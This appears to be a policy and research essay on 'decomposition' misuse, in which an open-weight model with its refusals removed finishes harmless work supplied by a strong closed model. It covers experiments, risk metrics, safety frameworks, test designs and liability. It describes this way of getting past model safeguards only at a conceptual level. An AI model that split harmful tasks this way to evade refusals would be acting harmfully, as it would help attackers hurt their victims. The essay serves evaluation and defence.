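A careful developer of an open-weight model assumes that other people will remove its refusals, as OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. The developer's test therefore doesn't rely on safeguards that an attacker could bypass by pairing the model with another. But the test doesn't measure how much the open model helps an attacker use other models' harmless answers. A strong model's work on the hard part of a task is useless to an attacker who can't complete the harmful part, and the open model may make that possible.

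Suppose a new open-weight model does the easy, harmful part 80% of the time instead of 60% but is no better at the hard part. Tested alone, its misuse rate rises from 3% to 4%, a change testers would probably miss. When it is combined with the strong model, the rate rises from 54% to 72%.

The relevant skill is the open model's ability to finish a task using work better than it could produce, without spoiling that work. Testing the model alone on the whole task barely measures this. In the code experiment, Mistral 7B and Mixtral were one point apart when tested alone and 18 points apart when paired with Opus. A developer could measure the skill before release by giving the open model finished, harmless work from a strong model and counting how often it then completes the harmful task.

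*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways of evaluating misuse: automated assessments, experts playing the attacker, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Testers could run any of these with a closed and an open model together. In a trial of an open-weight model, both groups should have access to the leading closed models, because real attackers would. If neither group has them, the trial measures what the open model adds for people who have no other AI.

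### Marginal risk already compares models

One objection is that serious risk assessment stopped looking at models in isolation some time ago. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) assesses open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models and older technology such as web search.

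*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises their six-step framework. Assessors specify the threat, then examine the risk and the defences that exist without open models. They present evidence of the marginal risk, consider how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions and uncertainty.

The objection is right that this framework compares models, but much depends on how an assessor makes the comparison. An existing model can be a substitute, which does the same job as the new one, or a complement, which does a different part of the job. An assessor who thinks only of substitutes compares the new model's score with the existing model's score. If the weak model in the example is already available and a company is about to release the strong one, that comparison gives

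M(S) − M(W) = 0% − 3% = −3 points

and the strong model appears safer than what people already have. The risk that the release adds is

M(W, S) − M(W) = 54% − 3% = 51 points

which is the misuse uplift from earlier. If the strong model is already available and the weak one is new, comparing scores gives an increase of 3 points, while the real increase is 54.

The definition of marginal risk does not require assessors to consider each model alone. An assessor can state in the first step that the attacker also has other models, and then take them into account in every later step. Jones and colleagues make the same connection and write that the marginal risk of even an aligned model could be large. They therefore object to a narrow use of marginal risk, not to the concept itself.

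To check whether gpt-oss would advance the biological abilities of open models, OpenAI compared its test scores with those of other open models, which treats the models as substitutes. This is reasonable if the existing models would be as useful as gpt-oss when paired with a frontier model, because adding another similar model then changes nothing. OpenAI's comparison makes this plausible for gpt-oss, but equal scores alone do not establish it, as the difference between Mistral 7B and Mixtral shows.

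Kapoor and colleagues also surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and disinformation, and found that past studies mostly failed to assess marginal risk clearly. A study of model pairs can fail in the same way if its weak model is much worse than the models an attacker could download. The uplift from GPT-5 was about 25 points over Qwen2.5-7B alone and zero over Qwen3-235B.

### Whether a skilled person needs the weak model

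A capable criminal can often do the easy, harmful part without a model. For example, many people who could use a flawed program could also add the flaw themselves, and someone who wants an insulting tweet can add the insult without a language model.

Suppose a skilled person does the easy part 95% of the time and the hard part 20% of the time. This person completes the whole task 19% of the time unaided and 85.5% of the time when the strong model does the hard part. A weak model that does the easy part 60% of the time doesn't help. The objection therefore refutes the claim that the open model is essential. But it also makes the closed model's test result more misleading, since a model that scored 0% by itself added 66.5 percentage points for someone with no second model.

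The open model helps people who lack the skill to do the harmful part, and it helps skilled people who want to automate the task. Jones and colleagues mainly study the second case.

Other objections concern parts of a task that no language model performs. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that the hard parts of a biological attack are practical, such as obtaining materials and working safely with living cells. If the invented task had a third, physical part at which the attacker succeeded 1% of the time whatever the models did, the attacker would succeed at the whole task 0.03% of the time with the weak model alone and 0.54% of the time with the pair. The pair would still be 18 times as successful, but the increase would be only about half a percentage point. That increase could matter a great deal for an attack that kills thousands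 of people, but hardly at all for a minor fraud.

### Whether safety belongs to models at all

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that, with a few exceptions, whether a model is safe depends on the setting in which people use it, so testing a model by itself cannot determine whether it is safe.

Their main example is phishing. The email that leads a victim to a fraudulent page may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the page or attachment, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They conclude that testers should stop asking whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. They also argue that defences belong mainly where the attack arrives, using tools such as email scanners and website blocklists.

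Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is close to the argument about pairs. Phishing is a decomposition attack in which one model writes the harmless email and the attacker supplies the rest. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, testing pairs of models only slightly improves a mistaken approach, since the attacker can also combine a model with a website, a stolen password or an accomplice.

The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects any blanket rule about where safety measures belong, arguing that some work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting of use. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions where the output is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but removed them because a model cannot know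 whether someone consented. A developer can still decide that its model will make no sexual images of anyone, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off.

In the image experiment, DALL-E 3 made almost no nude images itself, but it supplied realistic pictures of clothed people that Stable Diffusion then altered into nudes. Refusing to make the forbidden images did not stop it from contributing to them.

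External defences also differ from harm to harm. Email scanners have improved for decades, and they work equally well whether one model, two models or a person wrote the message. No comparable filter exists for a newly discovered software flaw that nobody has repaired. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences outside the model heavily burden everyone else, for example when people can no longer trust a realistic video.

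Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to study what attackers can do with the best available tools, so that defenders have early warning. Tests of pairs fit that purpose well, but developers may be reluctant to run them. A company can train its model to refuse if it finds the model giving a dangerous answer, but it has no similar fix if the model's harmless answers help an attacker, and it would have to admit that it is knowingly offering something useful to criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want independent testers to do this work.

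### Dividing the responsibility between models

We can't tell from a pair's success rate how much of the misuse each model is responsible for. The natural way to measure this is to remove one model and see how much the rate falls. In the invented example, removing the strong model cuts the rate from 54% to 3%, a loss of 51 points, or 94% of the success. Removing the weak model cuts it to 0%, a loss of 54 points. The two losses add up to 105 points, almost twice the pair's success rate.

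Nearly all of the success depends on both models, so removing either one eliminates nearly all of it. In the same way, a lock that needs two keys stays locked if either key is missing.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up. It credits each model with the average rise in the success rate when that model is added, taken over every order in which the models could have appeared. If the strong model comes first, it adds 0 points and the weak one then adds 54. If the weak model comes first, it adds 3 and the strong one then adds 51. The strong model's share is the average of 0 and 51, or 25.5 points, and the weak model's is the average of 54 and 3, or 28.5, for a total of 54.

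Suppose a second company offers an equally strong model. An attacker can use either, so the success rate stays at 54%.

| Models available | Model considered | Points lost if only this model disappears | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong, one weak | Strong | 51 | 25.5 |
| One strong, one weak | Weak | 54 | 28.5 |
| Two interchangeable strong, one weak | Each strong model | 0 | 8.5 |
| Two interchangeable strong, one weak | Weak | 54 | 37 |

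Each company can now truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing. If both keep their models available for that reason, the two models together add 51 points. The weak model's Shapley share has risen from 28.5 to 37, although the model itself hasn't changed. Any such share therefore depends on the whole set of available models, and a developer can't calculate its own without knowing what the others have released.

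Strong models can be nearly interchangeable in practice. Muse-Glimmer-30B solved the same six hacking tasks whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 helped it. Weak models can be interchangeable too. Casper and colleagues count thousands of altered models, and losing any one of them would probably make little difference.

The right measure depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model should ask how much the release would raise the misuse rate given everything already available, and the answer may be zero. A government or a group of companies deciding on a common rule should ask how much the rate would change if all the strong models changed together, which in the example is 51 points. A company can therefore honestly find that its own model adds no risk even when the strong models together add a large one.

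The problem also makes legal responsibility hard to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that if safety were a property of models, a company could be liable only when its model's safeguards failed. In a decomposition attack, the closed model's safeguards may work as intended, and the open model's developer may have released it assuming that its refusals would not last.

### Why an assessment expires

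Even a good test of model pairs covers only the models that existed at the time. Five strong models and 20 weak ones make 100 possible pairs, and one new strong model adds 20 more. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers must keep reassessing a model for as long as it is available.

Whether a model counts as strong or weak depends on its partner. In the script experiment, Claude 3 Haiku was the strong model when paired with Mixtral and the weak model when paired with Opus. A model that counted as strong at release may later be the weak partner of a better one.

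A closed model's developer can restrict or withdraw it if a new open-weight release makes its answers more dangerous, but an open model's developer can do neither if a later closed model makes the open one more dangerous, as in the training experiments of Kaunismaa and colleagues. The assessment of an open model before release therefore has to allow for models that do not exist yet.

Better open models also need less help. The next table extends the invented example by having the weak model improve at both parts while the strong model stays the same.

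| Weak model's success at the hard part | Weak model's success at the easy part | Weak model alone | Pair | Uplift from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 18% | 17.8 points |
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 54% | 51 points |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 72% | 32 points |
| 90% | 95% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 0 points |

As the weak model improves, the uplift first rises, because a very poor model can't make use of the help, and then falls, because a good one doesn't need it. The pair's misuse rate rises throughout. A falling uplift means the closed model matters less, which is good for its developer but not for potential victims. Assessors who track only the uplift may record an improvement while the danger grows.

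The lag between closed and open models indicates how long pairing them matters for a given ability. The UK AI Security Institute estimates this lag at about four to seven months for hacking. During that time, an attacker needs the closed model's help with difficult work that an open model can't yet do alone. Closed models improve too, so by the time an open model catches up, the newest closed models can do harder work, for which the attacker needs help again.

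Estimates of the lag vary with the skills compared. Casper and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 and 2025 of six to 12 months for general capabilities. The newer figure covers only hacking, so the difference between the two does not show that the lag has shrunk. The lag also describes only the best open-weight models, and someone limited to a smaller one may depend on a closed model for considerably longer.

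Combining models would still be useful for misuse even if open models caught up with closed ones. One reason is the speed and tools that a provider can offer. Brown and colleagues also consider a scenario in which the strongest models are willing to cause harm. An unguarded model that knows more about the world might then still gain from a safer, weaker one that reasons more consistently over a long task. A test that looked only for help from closed models to weaker open ones would miss this, because the open model would be the stronger of the two.

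In the experiments, the choice of weak model mattered more than the choice of strong model. A new open-weight model that is better at finishing other models' work may therefore be a stronger reason to repeat the tests than another closed model of similar ability. The closed models' developers would then have to repeat the tests because of another company's release, which they don't control.

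## How safety frameworks and release rules account for other models

To test models in pairs, a developer has to follow what other companies release. Whether it does so depends largely on rules it writes for itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, count at least 12 companies that have published a frontier safety framework, a document setting out the tests a developer will run and the protections it will add as its models become more capable. Governments have mostly required developers to disclose their practices and seldom prescribed particular tests, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

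A framework can treat other companies' models as a baseline of what people can already do, which usually makes a release look safer. Or it can treat them as tools that an attacker combines with the new model, which can only make the release look more dangerous.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach while publishing a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and EU rules. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a new version was on the way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still rated GPT-6 Astra under the existing framework.

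The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Manipulative tweets and most of the other tasks in the 2024 experiments fall far below that threshold.

OpenAI first measures what a model can do, using a version that almost never refuses and the best supporting software available. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with a "baseline of tools available in 2021". Because that baseline predates today's chatbots, OpenAI can't excuse a new model by pointing out that a rival's recent model gives the same help. The baseline also leaves out any unguarded open-weight model the novice might have, but this matters little at this stage, because the frontier model's score without refusals is usually an upper bound on what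 the two models can do together.

To judge its safeguards good enough, OpenAI must show that "all plausible known vectors of enabling severe harm are sufficiently addressed". It can do this by arguing that users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Researchers have published work on combining models since 2024, so on a strict reading combining them is a known vector that OpenAI has to address.

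The evidence that OpenAI suggests collecting is not very well suited to assessing misuse that pairs models. For the claim that users cannot extract the capability, it lists attacks by hired testers, the number of jailbreaks found in use, and results from public bounties and benchmarks. A decomposition attack could succeed even if all of these counts were zero. The monitoring evidence is more relevant because it includes aggregate usage patterns as well as single requests.

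In the same version, OpenAI stopped rerunning its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, calling that approach flawed. This removes the misleading near-zero score of a model that refuses everything. But none of the suggested evidence measures how much the model's permitted answers help someone who also has another model.

OpenAI uses other companies' models as a baseline when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews "any non-OpenAI deployments of models which have crossed the capability thresholds". A weak open-weight model has not crossed them, so the review excludes it even if it would be the best model for an attacker to combine with a frontier model.

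A further clause applies when a rival releases a model at the High level or above without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. No matching clause covers strengthening safeguards when a new open-weight model makes OpenAI's harmless answers more useful to an attacker.

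In a passage of the framework about models that act against their developers' wishes, OpenAI notes that safeguards against malicious users can also limit a misaligned model's use of "another model's capabilities". It does not extend this point to a malicious person who uses more than one model.

### How other companies describe the attacker

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* includes a survey of how 12 developers' policies, as of April 2026, describe the people who might misuse a model for weapons or hacking. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to people "with basic technical backgrounds" and, for new kinds of weapon, to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for weapons and "well-resourced state actors" for hacking. Several other policies describe no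 attacker.

None of the phrases the survey quotes from the 12 developers mentions which other AI models the attacker has. The closest, from the Abu Dhabi company G42, mentions fine-tuning and "agentic tool usage". The survey does not show that these companies ignore other models, because a policy could cover them elsewhere, as OpenAI's does. But a test team that follows a description such as "moderately resourced" has to decide for itself whether those resources include an unguarded open-weight model. Two teams could decide differently and publish results that look comparable.

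As a remedy, the taxonomy proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Other models are not a separate attribute, but they fit under two of the six. The lowest level of infrastructure covers whatever is publicly available, which would include a downloadable model. The third of five levels of technical skill covers building a workflow around a model, including "integrating external tools and APIs".

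On that reading, anyone can obtain the models, but only a fairly skilled person can combine them. This may understate the risk, because combining them takes less skill once someone has written and shared the software. A seventh attribute listing the models an attacker can use would settle the question.

### Guidance for open-weight releases

Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote their framework for open-weight models with staff of Z.AI, which develops the GLM models and releases open-weight models itself. They advise developers to compare a new open-weight model with "existing tools and proprietary models". If it offers only what is already cheap and easy to get, they consider the added risk minimal. Closed models are therefore part of the baseline, as other companies' models are for OpenAI, so under each set of rules the other side's models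 can become a reason for less caution.

Tse and colleagues also recommend basing the amount of testing on how the new model compares with the best closed ones. A release that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one that is well below them needs only simplified evaluation. But a weaker model can pose more risk when paired with a stronger one. In the code experiment of Jones and colleagues, Mistral 7B was far weaker than Claude 3 Opus, yet the two had the highest misuse rate of any pair. Under the recommendation, a model that far behind would need only simplified evaluation.

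Elsewhere in the guidance, Tse and colleagues note that a model with filtered training data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies while it is running, and that strong models can relearn removed knowledge from their prompts. A closed model could supply at least the pieces that look harmless. Filtering training data, the protection that best survives fine-tuning, may therefore be weaker against misuse that combines the two models.

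They also want developers to estimate the most that a well-resourced person could extract from the weights by fine-tuning. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) likewise list tests of deliberate retraining for harm as a priority before release. Whether such tests measure any of what an open and a closed model can do together depends on the training material. If the testers fine-tune the open model on a closed model's harmless answers, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did, the result includes part of what the pair can do.

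Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems with open-weight models, in five groups. Three of the groups concern resistance to tampering, meaning changes to the model itself. In a decomposition attack, the attacker may alter the weak model once to remove its refusals, but after that changes only its inputs. Casper and colleagues also ask whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data that has passed a filter, which is relevant to elicitation attacks.

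### A test of two models together

A developer could build a combined test from the designs that researchers have used since 2024.

1. Describe the attacker before running anything, including money, time and the number of attempts. A result with five attempts per task can differ greatly from one with 100.
2. Use a complete set of harmful tasks. Keeping only those that the weak model fails and the strong one refuses exaggerates the uplift.
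3. Choose the strongest partner available on the other side. For a closed model, this is an open-weight model with its refusals removed that the attacker could afford to run. For an open-weight model, it is a closed model with the safeguards that ordinary customers meet.
4. Run each model alone on the whole tasks. If the closed model's developer is running the test, it should add the helpful-only version.
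5. Run the one-model decomposition control with the open-weight model.
6. Run the pair with the same software, tasks and number of attempts.
7. Subtract the better of the open-weight model's two scores from the pair's score. The difference is the closed model's contribution.
8. Write down which events will make the result out of date.

This test would be easier for a closed developer, which can download any open-weight model and run everything on its own computers. An open developer has to send requests to a competitor's service, where they would look like an attack, and could lose its account before finishing the test. It would need the competitor's permission or an independent tester with access to both models.

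### The cost of testing pairs

Five weak models and three strong ones make 15 pairs. A full test also needs each strong model alone, each weak model alone, and the control for each weak model. With w weak and s strong models, the number of configurations is

ws + 2w + s

which is 15 + 10 + 3 = 28 here. At 100 tasks and five attempts per task, this makes 14,000 runs. Every new open-weight model then adds five configurations, or 2,500 runs, and every new closed model adds six, or 3,000. Running software is cheap compared with training a model, but grading dangerous answers may need scarce experts.

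A closed developer that tests its new model with only the strongest partner needs 2,000 runs across four configurations: each model alone, the control and the pair. If all eight developers did the same, they would cover seven different pairs, because the developers of the best weak model and the best strong model would test the same pair.

In their code experiment, Jones and colleagues tested all 15 pairings of five weak and three strong models, so their results show what testing only some of the pairs would have found.

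| Pairs tested | Number of pairs | Highest misuse rate found |
|---|---|---|
| Every weak model with every strong model | 15 | 49.7% |
| Every weak model with Opus, the strongest closed model | 5 | 49.7% |
| Opus with Mixtral, the weak model that scored highest alone | 1 | 31.3% |

Testing only Mixtral with Opus, the apparently strongest pair, would have understated the highest rate by 18 points. Six of the other 14 pairs did better, including two that used Haiku, the least capable of the three closed models. Testing Opus with every weak model would have found the worst case with a third of the pairs. In the script experiment, however, Mixtral was the best weak model both alone and in a pair, so testing only the apparently strongest pair would have been enough.

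These are only two experiments, but they suggest focusing effort on the open-weight model and choosing it by how well it finishes other models' work. General ability is a better guide to choosing the closed model, but not a reliable one, because a slightly less capable closed model that answers more questions can be the better partner. In Brown and colleagues' biology tests, Gemini 2.5 improved all four large open-weight models more than the newer GPT-5 did, perhaps because GPT-5 refused about half the subquestions.

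Testing one partner also misses differences between fields, since the best open-weight model for hacking may not be the best for chemistry. It misses larger combinations too. An attacker who can use any number of the eight models, with at least one from each side, has 31 × 7 = 217 sets to choose from. The threat model of Jones and colleagues suggests a way to test only one configuration, in which the attacking software has access to all eight models and picks one at each step. The result depends on how well the software chooses, though, and doesn't show which model made the difference.

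### When to test again

OpenAI reassesses a model after a significant change in how it offers the model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, or after an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after a material change in training data, training methods, architecture, tool use or release method. All of these triggers are changes the developer makes to its own model or how it is offered. OpenAI also promises to track new techniques for getting more out of models and to reassess its tests as needed, which it could interpret as covering new models that people could combine with its own.

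When a company tests a pair of models, events outside the company matter as much as events inside it. These would include the release of a new closed model, an open-weight model that finishes divided tasks better, a copy of a large open-weight model with its refusals removed, or new software for dividing tasks. Running the full test after each one would be impractical because altered copies appear constantly.

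Measuring how well each new open-weight model finishes a strong model's harmless work could serve as a screen and keep the number down. Only a model that clearly beats the current partner sets off a full test. Suppose the current partner finishes 60% of the tasks. To have an 80% chance of noticing a model that finishes 70%, the developer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 350

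tasks, or somewhat fewer if both models attempt the same ones. A screen with 50 tasks, the size of the biology benchmark, would usually miss such a difference.

### Who can act, and when

| Stage | Closed model's developer | Open-weight model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Train refusals, build filters, test with open-weight partners | Filter the training data, test with closed partners, decide whether to release |
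| At release | Limit who has access | Choose between staged access and full download |
| After release | Change filters, close accounts, restrict or withdraw the model | Publish warnings, ask hosting sites to remove copies |
| Cannot undo | Answers already given | Copies already downloaded |

Closed developers use limited release, blocking and monitoring. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave its hacking model to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026 and planned to extend it to other approved customers over the following weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, includes blocking and monitoring among its protections after release.

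An open-weight developer has to act before release. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending the release of any model in their most dangerous category. If they reclassify a model after release, they can only recommend measures by the rest of society, such as better defences. They also note that use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy to a hosting site.

The developer cannot test its model with closed models that don't exist yet, but it can estimate how much any of them could help. It gives the open-weight model flawless solutions, written or checked by experts, to the harmless parts of each task and measures how often the model completes the rest. In the invented example, the weak model does the easy, harmful part 60% of the time. The pair succeeds 54% of the time with the current strong model and would succeed 60% of the time with a perfect one. The test uses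 no closed model, so the developer also doesn't need access to a competitor's service.

The 60% is an upper limit only for that way of dividing the task. A future closed model might accept more of the work and leave easier work for the weak model, or users might improve the weak model by training it on the closed model's answers. The developer would therefore need to leave a margin.

### Who should answer for a pair

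The case for holding the closed model's developer responsible is that the developer controls the service. It supplies the difficult work, earns money from it, sees the requests and can change the service at any time. A company in that position usually has some duty to watch for abuse.

However, every safeguard may have worked as intended, and Sun and colleagues proved that the provider sometimes cannot tell an attacker from an honest user. Holding the provider liable for every answer an attacker misuses would push it to refuse requests across large parts of programming and chemistry, which would mostly hurt honest customers. The attacker might also switch to another closed model that can do the same work.

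The open-weight developer made one irreversible decision, to release the weights, knowing that someone would probably remove the refusals. An unskilled attacker could not finish the task without a model that complies. These are good reasons to hold the developer responsible for foreseeable uses.

The reasons against are also strong. The open model may add almost nothing alone, and the capability that made the difference came from a company its developer can't influence. Someone else removed the refusals, and thousands of other compliant models exist. Open weights also bring real benefits, which Tse and colleagues describe, including independent research and use by people who must keep their data on their own computers. A rule that made developers liable for every combination could end open release.

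As Tse and colleagues describe the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of open models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on a closed model's answers could meet that condition. Passing one model's answers to another at the time of use alters neither model, so this rule doesn't make anyone the provider of the pair.

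It is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harm, and Tse and colleagues leave the question open. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many parties in several countries, which makes responsibility harder to trace. Using an open model together with a frontier model adds another company, and possibly another country, to that chain.

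A workable division of responsibility would base each developer's duties on what it can do. Before release, the open-weight developer would test how well its model finishes other models' work, and publish the result. The closed developer would test its model together with the best open-weight models for as long as it sells access, and restrict the few kinds of answer found to help attackers most. Each developer could then be held responsible for skipping its own tests, but not for everything an attacker built with both models.

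Staged release could give closed developers some warning of new open-weight models that might be combined with theirs. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it opened general access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. If closed developers were among such partners, they could test the new model in combination with their own and adjust their safeguards before the weights were published. Competitors might be unwilling to show each other unreleased models, in which case an independent tester could test the models together for both.
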